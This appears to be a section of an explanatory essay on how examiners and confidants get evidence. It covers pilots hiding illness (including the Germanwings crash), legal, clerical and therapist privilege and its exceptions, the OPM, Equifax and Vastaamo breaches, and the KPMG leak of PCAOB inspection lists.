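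Public certifiers also answer to politicians, who control their budgets and may badly want a particular verdict. The Foreign Office earned no fee for clearing Peter Mandelson, but it worked for a government that had already announced his appointment.

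## Do people hide from an examiner who can end their career?

An honest and independent examiner can still pass an unfit person who lies. Pilots have a strong reason to lie about mental illness, because admitting to it can end their career and no blood test will reveal it.

### What the examiner asks

An American pilot first fills in a form and certifies that the answers are true. The questions cover current medicines, past illnesses (including mental disorders), recent visits to health professionals and drink-driving convictions. An examiner, usually a doctor in private practice, goes through the answers and gives the pilot a physical examination. *Aviation Safety* (2008), a report by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, says that a computer picks out worrying answers for FAA staff to review and that the agency checks every applicant against a register of driving offences.

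In 2007 examiners issued certificates in about 88% of cases. In fiscal year 2023 they deferred 25,564 of 445,613 examinations to the FAA, according to the Department of Transportation. After a deferral, the pilot may wait months for a decision.

American airline captains have to renew their medical certificates every year until they turn 40, and every six months after that. Between examinations, the system depends on pilots to report on themselves. European rules, for example, require pilots to consult an examiner if their health declines or they start taking a medicine that might affect their flying. The airline sees only the certificate, so it can't tell when a pilot should have reported something and didn't.

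### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until he was alone in the cockpit, kept the captain locked out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Aviation doctors already knew that the Germanwings co-pilot had suffered from depression, according to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by France's air accident investigators. He had a severe episode during his training in 2008 and 2009, and the medical centre at Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, refused to renew his medical certificate. In July 2009 he got a new one with a waiver that would lapse if the depression came back. Examiners renewed the certificate every year until 2014, judging his mental health from his behaviour and conversation. The waiver didn't require them to involve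 a psychiatrist, and they never did.

In December 2014 he began seeing doctors about poor sleep and vision problems. Eye specialists could find no physical cause for the vision problems. The table covers his last five weeks.

| Date in 2015 | What the doctors did | Did the airline hear? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | One signed him off work for 8 days; another referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist | No |
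| 22 February | Signed him off for 3 days | Apparently |
| 9 March | Signed him off (end date unknown) | No |
| 10 March | Referred him to a psychiatric hospital for a possible psychosis | No |
| 12 March | Signed him off for 19 days | No |
| 18 March | Signed him off for 5 days | Apparently |

The doctors correctly judged him unfit to work, but they relied on him to tell his employer. He seems to have handed in a sick note that expired on 22 March and withheld one that lasted until the end of the month, and he flew again on 23 March.

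None of the pilot's doctors warned the authorities. A German doctor who broke a patient's confidence could go to prison for up to a year. The law made an exception for "imminent danger" but didn't define it, and the BEA thought the doctors had probably assumed that the pilot would stay at home.

The BEA could only guess at why he didn't report himself. The illness may have damaged his judgement, and he stood to lose a career he had wanted badly. He had also borrowed about €41,000 for his training. Germanwings' insurance would have paid him a lump sum of nearly €59,000 if he had become permanently unfit to fly, but nothing would have replaced his salary. In an email that December he complained that the waiver was making it hard to buy insurance against losing his income, so his known history of depression had made it more expensive to admit to a relapse.

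The BEA recommended clear rules requiring doctors to inform the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to endanger the public, with legal protection for doctors who do so. It also wanted airlines to soften the financial blow of losing a licence, and regulators to spell out when pilots could fly while taking antidepressants. It warned that carrying out only some of its recommendations could be counterproductive. France's largest pilots' union opposed the change on confidentiality, according to The Durango Herald, because pilots who feared exposure might not seek treatment at all. (When a confidant should break the seal is a question for the next section.)

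### How many pilots hide something?

Of 3,765 pilots who answered an American online survey, 56% said they had at some point avoided healthcare because they feared losing their right to fly. The neurologist William Hoffman and colleagues published this much-quoted figure in 2022, and *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used the same data.

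That figure includes some fairly mild behaviour, such as seeking informal medical advice. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that 26.8%, or 994 pilots, said they had misrepresented or withheld information. About 7% had not disclosed a prescription medicine.

Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023) reports that the researchers recruited respondents through Air Force clinics and social media advertisements. Pilots with a grievance against the FAA may have been keener to answer, while those with the most to hide may not have trusted a promise of anonymity, so the true share could be higher or lower. Most respondents didn't fly for a living. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 66% of paid civilian pilots had avoided care, compared with 44% of unpaid ones.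 This comparison is probably more informative than the overall figure, since the researchers recruited both groups in much the same way, and it suggests that people hide more when their income is at stake.

For *Under-Reporting of Self-Reported Medical Conditions in Aviation*, Strand, Lystrup and Martinussen (2022) avoided the problem of open recruitment by inviting nearly everyone on the Norwegian aviation regulator's medical register. Only 17.9% of the 9,027 people invited replied. Of those, 11.6% admitted having withheld something from an examiner, and the share among commercial pilots was 15.9%. If everyone who didn't reply had been honest with examiners, the overall share would be about 2%, but the researchers think 11.6% is too low because some respondents would still not have admitted withholding information.

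The pilots who hide things also seem to be less healthy than the rest. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,220 members of a pilots' union, and 28% said that fear of losing their certificate kept them from telling the examiner about psychological symptoms. Of the pilots who answered the question, about two thirds of those who screened positive for an anxiety disorder on a standard questionnaire were hiding their symptoms, compared with just over a quarter of those without signs of anxiety. An examiner who relies on what pilots say will therefore underestimate how common mental illness is and miss many of the pilots who most need help.

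Strand and colleagues cite an American study that used autopsies of pilots who died in accidents, so its results don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer a survey. Of the 223 pilots who had psychiatric or other mind-altering medicines in their bodies, only 14 had declared them, whereas 69 of the 149 with heart medicines had declared those. Pilots who crash may be less honest than other pilots, but that doesn't obviously explain why they declared heart medicines so much more often.

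### Checking pilots against other records

A regulator can also compare what pilots declare with what they have told another agency. In 2005 investigators checked Californian pilots against Social Security disability records and found 48 who hadn't told the FAA about disqualifying conditions, according to GAO. Legal concerns then discouraged the FAA from making such checks routinely.

In 2019, investigators at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began a much larger check, comparing disability payments with a list of veterans who held pilot's licences. This led the FAA to investigate about 4,800 pilots, according to *5,000 US pilots suspected of hiding major health issues* (Gulf News, reprinted from the Washington Post, 2023). The FAA ordered about 60 of them to stop flying immediately, but said the vast majority could safely continue while it reviewed their records. About 2,250 cases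 involved recording errors or conditions the pilots had already reported, according to a summary by the NBAA, a business aviation association (2023).

A mismatch between a pilot's VA and FAA records doesn't show which agency had the wrong information. Veterans receive more money if the VA thinks they are very ill, and keep their licences if the FAA thinks they are well, so some may have exaggerated to the VA and others may have hidden illnesses from the FAA. Officials said some pilots had stayed silent on the advice of their own FAA examiners.

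The FAA later decided not to punish certain veterans if they corrected their records and took a new examination, according to Aero Crew News' *The VA & FAA*. An amnesty like this gives people who have already lied a reason to tell the truth. But if pilots come to expect amnesties, they have less reason to be honest the first time.

### Making honesty less costly

Since 2010 the FAA has allowed some pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants, under medical supervision. Getting permission can be slow, which penalizes pilots who can't work while they wait. In May 2026 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel told the President and Congress about significant delays (*Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns*, 2026). FAA material in the office's file on the case describes waiting times as one of the biggest deterrents to reporting an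 illness. It also shows a 96% fall in the number of cases that had waited more than 180 days.

A bill that the House of Representatives passed in September 2025 would give the FAA two years to revise its rules to encourage disclosure, according to AOPA's *House passes pilot mental health bill*. The agency would have to carry out 24 recommendations from an expert committee and would get $13.7 million a year to recruit and train examiners, including psychiatrists, according to Plane & Pilot's *Aviation Mental Health Reform Clears U.S. House*.

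Daleo (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* that the Senate unanimously passed its own version of the Mental Health in Aviation Act in late September 2026, along with a bill to clarify which medicines pilots can take. The House and Senate then still had to agree on a single text.

European rules have required airlines to give pilots access to a non-punitive support programme since February 2021. Trained fellow pilots usually run these programmes, and a pilot can talk to them before deciding whether to involve an examiner. To preserve pilots' trust, the programmes keep few detailed records, as the BEA points out, so it is hard to know how well they work. Germanwings pilots already had access to peer support in 2015, but the BEA found no sign that the co-pilot had used it.

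### A narrower question for security clearances

Applicants for an American security clearance used to have to report most mental health treatment from the previous seven years, with exceptions such as marriage and grief counselling. Since 2017 the form has asked about court-ordered treatment, hospital stays, a short list of serious diagnoses, and any condition that substantially harms the applicant's judgement or reliability. Someone who sees a therapist about ordinary anxiety usually has nothing to report. The narrower questions lose very little useful evidence and remove a reason to avoid therapy.

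The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has also tried to reassure applicants by publishing figures. Of roughly 97,000 cases involving psychological issues between 2012 and 2020, only 62, or about one in 1,600, ended in a refusal or a lost clearance for psychological reasons alone. That count leaves out anyone refused over a mix of problems, such as depression and debt, and anyone too worried to apply. Still, an applicant deciding whether to see a therapist can reasonably find the figure reassuring.

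### Do harsher verdicts make the evidence worse?

Grounding every pilot who admits to depression looks like the cautious choice, but it could leave more dangerous pilots in the air. Suppose that 10 pilots are so depressed that they are dangerous. Under a strict rule, 20% of them admit to depression and the regulator grounds those 2. Under a lenient rule, 60% admit to it, and examiners ground only the pilots they recognise as dangerous. If they recognise 80% of the dangerous pilots who come forward, they ground about 5. The lenient rule catches more dangerous pilots whenever

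(share who admit it under the lenient rule) × (share of those whom examiners recognise) > (share who admit it under the strict rule).

However, a severely ill pilot may expect to lose the certificate under either rule. If only 20% of the dangerous pilots come forward under the lenient rule, as under the strict one, examiners will catch fewer than 2 of them, and the strict rule does slightly better. A lenient rule probably helps most when it persuades pilots to seek treatment early, so that a doctor is already monitoring them if they get worse. Examiners knew about the Germanwings co-pilot's earlier depression, but this helped little without regular psychiatric checks.

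There is good evidence that fear makes pilots hide things, but much less evidence that milder consequences would make them honest. In the French survey, 54% said they would report their symptoms if doing so couldn't affect their career, but they were only predicting their own behaviour. The American and Canadian regulators both allow some pilots to fly on antidepressants, yet Hoffman and colleagues found that 55% of Canadian pilots had avoided care, almost the same share as in the US. In Norway, commercial pilots with loss-of-licence insurance were more likely to admit hiding something than those without it (17.6% against 10.2%), although the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Money may matter less than the BEA hoped, perhaps because flying is also a large part of how pilots see themselves.

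The argument for leniency is much weaker when the examiner can measure the condition directly. A stricter eyesight standard doesn't make pilots' eyes harder to test, and an examiner who could read a digital mind might be in a similar position. In the Norwegian survey, people who saw their examiner as authoritative and thought check-ups were good at finding problems were less likely to have hidden anything. This may mean a good examination discourages lying, or just that people who had hidden something successfully had learned how little the examination finds.

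A regulator can obtain medical records without the pilot's help, but a pilot can avoid creating an awkward record by not seeing a doctor. The BEA found evidence of depressed pilots who refused medication because taking it would have grounded them. More thorough checks of medical records would catch some pilots who lie on the form, but would give others another reason to go without treatment.

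## When should a confidant break the seal?

French pilots objected to letting doctors report them because pilots might then stop seeing doctors. Lawyers, clergy and therapists use much the same argument to defend their own silence, which the law often protects with a privilege. But their silence can leave an innocent man in prison or a child with an abuser, so nearly every system allows some exceptions.

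### What privilege covers

Privilege is stronger than ordinary confidentiality. The *Summary and recommendations* (2020) of the Australian Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants explains that a court can order someone to reveal confidential information, but not privileged information unless an exception applies.

Lawyer-client privilege covers what a client and lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice, but not the facts themselves. In a civil case, a client who has told a lawyer about signing a contract may still have to say in court whether they signed it. The privilege belongs to the client, so the lawyer can't waive it, and in the US it normally survives the client's death.

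The table gives the usual American position, though the details vary by state.

| | Lawyer | Clergy | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the privilege covers | Confidential talk for legal advice | Confidential talk with a spiritual adviser | Confidential talk during diagnosis or treatment |
| Who can waive it | The client | Usually the penitent; in some states the cleric must agree too | The patient |
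| Planned crime or fraud | No privilege if the client wants help committing it | Usually no specific exception | Varies |
| Threatened death or serious injury | The lawyer may reveal it, and in a few states must | Rarely a duty to warn | Most states require or allow the therapist to act |
| Child abuse | Usually no duty to report | Varies; many states exempt confession | Must report |

The crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege depends on what the client wanted from the lawyer. A client's question about whether last year's deal was illegal is privileged, but a request for help forging the paperwork for the next one isn't. If the two sides disagree about what the client wanted, a judge can read the disputed documents without making them public.

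### Do innocent people need it?

The usual argument for privilege is that people speak freely only if nobody can use their words against them. In 1996 the US Supreme Court accepted this argument for therapists, in a case about a police officer who had sought counselling after killing a man on duty. The majority thought courts would lose little evidence by recognising the privilege, because without it patients wouldn't say the damaging things in the first place.

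In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham rejected the argument for letting lawyers keep their clients' secrets. He reasoned that an innocent client has nothing to confess, so making the lawyer testify would do that client little harm. A guilty client would get less help with a false defence, which Bentham welcomed. But he wanted to protect Catholic confession, because forcing priests to testify would oppress believers and produce very little evidence once people stopped confessing.

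Bentham's reasoning about priests also weakens his case against privilege for lawyers. Suppose 100 guilty clients would confide in a lawyer under a privilege, and only 10 would do so without it. Abolishing the privilege gives the courts at most 10 confessions and leaves the other 90 clients with lawyers who don't know the facts. Some of those lawyers, had they known, might have talked a client out of a further crime.

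Innocent people also don't always know which facts will hurt them. A woman who hit an attacker might hide from her lawyer that she was there, not realising that self-defence would clear her. Bentham's argument is more convincing for experienced clients, such as a company with its own legal department, because they already know which facts to hide.

### Resigning loudly

A lawyer who discovers that a client is using the lawyer's work to commit fraud has to stop helping, but may not be free to say why. In 1980 the law firm for O.P.M. Leasing, a New York computer-leasing company, learned that its client had been borrowing money against fake leases. The firm resigned and kept the reason to itself. O.P.M. hired new lawyers and borrowed millions more the same way.

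In a *noisy withdrawal*, the lawyer resigns and disowns earlier statements, for example by telling a bank to stop relying on an opinion letter. The American Bar Association's model rules allow this in some circumstances. The lawyer doesn't directly reveal any of the client's confidences, but the bank can guess that something in the letter was false.

How much the bank should infer depends on how often lawyers do the same thing for innocent reasons. Suppose that 1% of clients are committing fraud, and that half of their lawyers resign. If lawyers for honest clients resign 5% of the time, over unpaid bills or personal quarrels, the chance that a client whose lawyer resigns is a fraudster is

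(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

If lawyers for honest clients disown their work only 0.1% of the time, the chance of fraud after a noisy withdrawal is about 83%. If cautious lawyers start disowning letters over innocent mistakes, raising that rate to 2%, the chance falls to about 20%. The bank would still be unwise to ignore the withdrawal, but it would usually be suspecting an honest client.

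A reliable noisy withdrawal therefore reveals most of what the client wanted to hide. It still protects the details, such as who else was involved, and the lawyer doesn't become a witness. Clients may confide less in a lawyer who might withdraw this way, which is partly why bar associations fought a 2002 proposal to require it of some lawyers for listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the proposal. Its rules instead require lawyers to take evidence of serious lawbreaking to the company's leaders, and allow them to tell the commission in some cases.

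Auditors' resignations are easier to interpret. A listed American company must announce that its auditor has left and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with that description. Investors can therefore tell some routine departures from worrying ones without seeing the audit file.

### Alton Logan

In January 1982 a gunman killed a security guard at a McDonald's in Chicago, and police arrested Alton Logan, who was innocent. The killer, Andrew Wilson, was soon in custody for murdering two police officers. He told his public defenders, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, that he had shot the guard as well. They signed a statement that Logan wasn't responsible and sealed it in a metal box, which Coventry kept at home.

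A jury convicted Logan, and two jurors' votes saved him from a death sentence. Wilson's lawyers later said they would have tried to stop an execution, but they didn't think the rules allowed them to prevent a life sentence. Wilson had agreed to let them reveal his confession after his death. He died in November 2007, and Logan left prison the following April after 26 years.

Massachusetts lets a lawyer reveal a confidence to prevent a wrongful imprisonment. If Illinois had allowed this in 1982, a careful lawyer would have warned Wilson about the exception, and Wilson might have said nothing. Logan would then have been no worse off, and if Wilson had talked anyway, Logan might have gone free.

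Wilson, who was himself facing a possible death sentence, had the most to lose from the exception. A narrower rule could let lawyers reveal such a confession but stop prosecutors from using it, or any evidence it led them to, against the client. Wilson would then have had less reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors would dislike this rule because they might have to free one man without being able to convict the other, but they didn't convict Wilson of the guard's murder under the existing rules either.

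### Child abuse and confession

Most of the Catholic Church's silence about child abuse had nothing to do with confession. Parents and victims complained to bishops, who often filed the complaints away and moved the priest to another parish. The secrecy of confession gave the bishops no excuse for keeping these complaints from the police. In 2018 a Pennsylvania grand jury, relying heavily on the dioceses' own records, named about 300 priests in six dioceses and counted more than 1,000 identifiable victims.

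In some cases, clergy did learn of abuse through confession. Michael McArdle, a former priest in Queensland, swore in an affidavit that he had confessed about 1,500 times to abusing children, to some 30 priests over 25 years. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that an Arizona father had told his Mormon bishop he was abusing his daughter. The bishop didn't report him, and the abuse continued for years. Arizona normally requires clergy to report child abuse but lets them withhold what they hear in confession.

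Washington State tried to take this decision away from clergy. Sowersby (2025), in *WA backs off requiring clergy to report abuse learned in confession*, reports that the governor signed a law in May 2025 adding clergy to the people who must report suspected child abuse. The law made no exception for confession, although other professionals kept their exceptions for privileged conversations. According to Courthouse News, clergy would have had to alert the authorities but not testify in court about what they heard.

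Catholic bishops sued before the law took effect, saying it forced priests to choose between "eternal damnation or criminal prosecution". A priest who reveals a confession faces automatic excommunication, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Paul D Etienne v Robert Ferguson*. The federal government joined the bishops and argued that the law denied priests equal protection.

In July 2025, Judge David Estudillo blocked the state from applying the law to confession, finding that this violated the priests' free exercise of religion. The state settled in October. The final order, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Motion to Enter Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2025), permanently bars the state from enforcing the law against clergy for what they learn solely in confession or other privileged religious conversations.

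Clergy must still report abuse they learn about outside confession. A priest who hears about a case in confession and then from a teacher would presumably have to report what the teacher said. The church has long supported mandatory reporting everywhere except in confession, according to Becket (2025), a religious-liberty law firm that represented the bishops.

Because Washington agreed not to appeal, no higher court has ruled on the question. A state that removed the privilege from every profession in child abuse cases would be harder to accuse of singling out religion. But it would then have to decide whether lawyers should report clients who come to them for a defence, and few legislators seem to want to make that decision.

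It is also unclear how many children the Washington law would have protected. Some abusers would have stopped confessing, so priests couldn't have urged them to turn themselves in. McArdle's affidavit suggests that hearing confessions doesn't always achieve much either.

### The barrister who informed on her clients

Nicola Gobbo, a defence barrister in Melbourne, represented many people involved in the city's "gangland wars" while secretly informing on them to Victoria Police. According to the Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants, the police registered her as an informer three times. The first was in 1995, before she had qualified as a lawyer, and the last ran from 2005 to 2009.

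One of Gobbo's clients, whom the royal commission calls Mr Cooper, made drugs for a crime syndicate. Gobbo told the police about his laboratory, and they arrested him. When they encouraged him to give evidence against his associates, he asked for his lawyer, Gobbo, who came to the station and advised him to cooperate. He made more than 40 statements, which helped convict 26 people.

Another client, Rob Karam, left shipping papers with her for safekeeping. She copied them for the police, who used them to trace 4.4 tonnes of ecstasy hidden in tomato tins. After Karam's arrest she billed him $550 for appearing at a bail application, according to AAP's *Tomato tin ecstasy importer denied Lawyer X appeal*.

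The royal commission concluded that Gobbo's informing may have affected the convictions of 1,011 people. For 887 of them, the problem was that she had represented them without telling them she was an informer. The commission found more specific grounds for concern about the other 124, such as evidence she had helped the police obtain. The total doesn't show how many people were innocent or had unfair trials.

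By the time the commission reported in November 2020, courts had overturned the convictions of two former clients, both of whom had spent years in prison. In October 2025 Victoria's Court of Appeal ruled on three drug convictions of Tony Mokbel, whom Gobbo had informed on while acting as his lawyer. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Summary of judgment in the matter of Mokbel v The King* (2025) describes a different result for each:

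- In the first case, Gobbo and the police had together obtained critical evidence from another of her clients. The court acquitted Mokbel.
- The second case was a step further removed from the misconduct, and the court ordered a new trial. Prosecutors decided not to hold one, partly because of Mokbel's health and the time he had already served, according to the Office of Public Prosecutions Victoria's *Statement on Mokbel retrial decision*.
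- In the third case, the misconduct hadn't affected the evidence, and Mokbel's other lawyers had told him he had no defence. The court upheld the conviction.

AAP's *Kingpin Mokbel avoids more jail for drug trafficking* (2025) reports that Mokbel later received no further prison time for the third offence. Karam lost his own appeal despite the copied papers, so a lawyer's betrayal doesn't automatically undo a conviction.

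Some of these clients were dangerous, and the police got evidence they might not have found otherwise. But the police also made some serious crimes impossible to punish. The Court of Appeal called Mokbel's alleged offending "serious and evil" but wouldn't have allowed a jury to hear some of the most important evidence.

The police then kept Gobbo's role as an informer secret. They didn't get legal advice about her until October 2011, and from 2016 they fought in court to stop prosecutors from telling seven convicted people about her. They argued, reasonably, that revealing an informer's identity would endanger her. But the secrecy also meant that people stayed in prison without knowing they might have grounds for appeal. Australia's highest court allowed the disclosure in 2018.

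Gobbo sued the state over her exposure and lost. AAP's *Gobbo's Lawyer X lawsuit against state dismissed* reports that the judge called exposure "an inherent risk" of her choice to inform.

### The duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist had the campus police detain Poddar briefly, but his superior decided against holding him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her, and her parents sued.

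"The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the California Supreme Court wrote. The court first ruled that therapists must warn a patient's potential victims. After rehearing the case two years later, in 1976, it changed this to a duty to protect them, which therapists could meet by giving a warning or in other ways. Weinstock, Vari and colleagues (2006), in *Back to the Past in California*, point out that people often went on calling it a duty to warn.

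Most other states adopted some version of the rule. Therapists predicted that violent patients would hide their thoughts or avoid treatment, and that some therapists would turn such patients away. If they were right, the rule might save the people therapists warned but endanger others.

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate overall by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people each year. Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), contains an earlier version of the study, which covers 1981 to 2003.

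The method measures how much homicides changed in each state after it adopted a duty, and subtracts the change in other states over the same years. For example, if homicides rose by 8% in a state that adopted a duty and by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the duty would be 5 percentage points. Edwards also adjusted for unemployment, police spending, drug use and other influences on crime, and allowed each state its own long-term trend.

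Several checks support the result. The estimate was about 7 percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, which a therapist could rarely have helped a victim avoid. The duties had no consistent effect on car theft, robbery or other theft, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime. Homicides also didn't start rising before the duties took effect.

Still, 5% of all homicides is a suspiciously large effect. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that were true in the US and the duties affected only these people, they would have had to commit about half again as many killings to produce the effect. The required increase would be smaller if the duties also kept many dangerous people out of treatment, but the study doesn't measure whether they did.

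Timing is another problem, because many states adopted their duties in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities at different speeds. Edwards had to measure crack use indirectly, through drug deaths in some years and federal cocaine arrests in others. Comparisons of this kind can also mislead when a law's effect changes over time, because states that have already adopted the law are part of the comparison group for states that adopt it later. California contributes no before-and-after comparison because its duty began five years before the data start.

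There is also no good direct evidence that patients kept quiet. In a 1993 survey that Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But Edwards acknowledges that therapists disliked the duty and had a reason to exaggerate its harm.

*Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) suggests that expanding psychiatrists' liability for patient suicides may similarly backfire. The two studies share an author and deal with different laws, so the second is only weak support for the first. Together they give good reason to doubt that a duty to warn saves lives overall, but they are not enough to conclude that it causes more deaths.

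### Fixed exceptions or the confidant's judgement?

In Edwards's data, ten states and Washington, D.C., allowed therapists to warn but didn't require it. Edwards found no significant effect on homicides there and recommended either that approach or no duty at all. But only six of these eleven jurisdictions adopted their rule during the years he studied, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that discretion is safer.

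The main advantage of a fixed exception is that people can learn about it before they speak. A patient who knows that a therapist must report a threat against a named person can still talk about anger, drinking or a divorce. If the therapist may report whatever seems dangerous, the patient has to guess what the therapist will report. A fixed rule also makes it harder for an employer, a church or the police to press a confidant to speak or stay silent.

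But rules miss cases that their writers didn't foresee. Wilson's lawyers could find an exception for an execution but not for a life sentence. A strict duty to report can also lead therapists to report too often, because they can lose a lawsuit for ignoring a real threat but risk much less by passing on an idle one.

Letting confidants decide suits cases that depend on the details, but they often have strong personal reasons to keep quiet. The Arizona bishop was free to report the father and didn't, and the Germanwings co-pilot's doctors stayed silent despite a vague exception for imminent danger. The law gave Gobbo no such discretion, but in practice she and the police decided when to betray her clients, and both benefited from it.

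California law now combines the two approaches by fixing when a therapist must act but leaving some choice about how. A therapist who warns both the potential victim and the police is immune from being sued, according to *No duty to warn in California* (2014). If a warning might make the patient more dangerous, the therapist can take other steps, and is liable only if those steps were negligent. This seems better than requiring a warning every time, though it still relies on therapists to recognise a serious threat.

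A confidant could also let someone independent decide. The Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants concluded that a court, rather than the police, should have decided whether to keep Gobbo's role secret. Wilson's lawyers could have taken their sealed statement to a judge if the law had provided a private hearing and protected Wilson from the result. A judge would have had years to consider Logan's case, but a therapist whose patient is threatening to kill someone that night may have only a few hours.

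## What happens when the sealed files get out?

Andrew Wilson's lawyers kept his confession in a metal box, so a burglar who found it would have learned one man's secret. Most certifiers now keep their evidence in databases that cover thousands or millions of people. They have also already collected much of the information a blackmailer would look for. A clearance investigator asks about debts, drugs, arrests and foreign lovers because these make someone vulnerable to pressure, and records the answers with the person's name and address.

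Certifiers usually need this evidence for a few months but keep it for years, so a thief who breaks in once can copy many years of files. An agency that investigates 2 million people a year and keeps each file for 16 years, for example, will hold about 32 million files, some of them about the same people.

### Three breaches

| | Office of Personnel Management | Equifax | Vastaamo |
|---|---|---|---|
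| Announced | 2015 | 2017 | 2020 |
| What the thieves took | Background investigation files, some with fingerprints | Identity and financial details | Psychotherapy notes |
| How old the records were | Mostly from 2000 onwards | Some older than Equifax had any need to keep | Up to about ten years |
| People affected | 21.5 million | About 146 million | About 33,000 |
| Main danger | Spying | Identity theft | Blackmail |

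The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was running background checks for most of the US government when hackers stole its files. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the stolen files covered 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million other people, mostly their spouses and partners. Some contained investigators' notes of interviews, and about 5.6 million included fingerprints. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the hackers copied the background files in July and August 2014 and the fingerprints in March 2015, less than a month before OPM noticed. A former intelligence official called the files "crown-jewels material", but OPM had spent only a small fraction of what other agencies spent on cybersecurity, according to The Intercept (2016).

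American officials named China as the leading suspect in the theft, and its foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as "absurd logic" (The Japan Times, 2015). A foreign intelligence service could use the files to find officials with debts or secrets. It could also use them to identify possible CIA officers. The CIA kept its own personnel records, so an American diplomat in Beijing who didn't appear in the stolen files might work for the agency. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from Beijing as a precaution.

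The government's remedies mostly dealt with identity theft. It signed contracts worth up to $756 million for credit monitoring and similar services, and agreed to a $63 million settlement for people who could show a financial loss. Only about 5,000 people qualified, and they received $4.8 million in total, according to Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025). People whose fingerprints and family history had reached a foreign government got nothing from the settlement if they had lost no money or working time. Credit monitoring can't help much with that harm either, because people can't change their fingerprints or their past.

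People need some way to correct mistakes in their credit files, and the hackers who stole data from the credit bureau Equifax got in through its website for disputing them. They could do so because Equifax hadn't installed a security update. Verdict, a business news site, reports that the hackers sent 9,000 queries to dozens of databases and stayed undetected for more than six weeks.

Britain's data protection regulator fined Equifax £500,000, the legal maximum at the time, for failing to protect the data of 15 million Britons. It found that Equifax had kept some of the data longer than necessary, according to the BBC's *Equifax fined by ICO over data breach that hit Britons*. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with American regulators and states. US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft in 2020, and China again denied involvement.

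Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, didn't certify anyone, but its records held the kind of things people tell only a confidant. Its patient database was open to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019, according to *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026). A hacker copied the database in 2018. The Finnish regulator concluded that Vastaamo must have known by March 2019 that patient data had gone missing, but the company reported an attack only in September 2020, according to *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (EDPB, 2022).

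The hacker tried to extort money from Vastaamo, then from its patients. More than 24,000 people reported demands for money, and therapy notes appeared online. A district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki in 2024 of crimes including nearly 21,000 blackmail attempts, SecurityWeek reported. In February 2026, an appeals court sentenced him to almost seven years in prison, and Finland's Supreme Court has since refused to hear his case. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (13 July 2026) reports that he is now wanted. He had been free during the appeal because he had already spent so long in custody. His lawyer believes he has left Finland, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Kivimäki denies the attack.

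Vastaamo itself was fined €608,000 ten months after it went bankrupt. In December 2025 an appeals court acquitted its former chief executive. The law required "appropriate" security, but the court found that it didn't specifically require Vastaamo to encrypt the records or replace patients' names with codes. Most of the punishment came too late to protect anyone, even though the threat of punishment and lost business is supposed to make certifiers careful.

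In 2025 TransUnion, another credit bureau, announced that hackers had taken personal data on about 4.4 million Americans through a third-party customer support application. The same year hackers broke into Britain's Legal Aid Agency, which decides who qualifies for a publicly funded lawyer. They downloaded data about people who had applied since 2010, most of whose cases the agency had decided long before. The data may have included applicants' criminal records and debts.

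### When the subject learns what the examiner will check

A leak can also tell the subject of an examination what will be examined. The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, inspects a sample of each firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm. In 2013 it inspected 50 of KPMG's audits and found deficiencies in 23. KPMG wanted better results, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm.

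The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) sets out what happened next, and KPMG admitted these facts. Sweet brought KPMG a list of its audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. He testified that a senior partner told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Most of the working papers for the audits on that 2015 list were already locked, so KPMG doesn't seem to have changed any. In March 2016 another PCAOB official, angry about missing a promotion, read the names of 13 KPMG clients over the phone to a former colleague at the firm. KPMG could still edit the papers for these clients, and its staff reviewed and revised those for seven of them, all banks, after the firm had published its opinions on their accounts.

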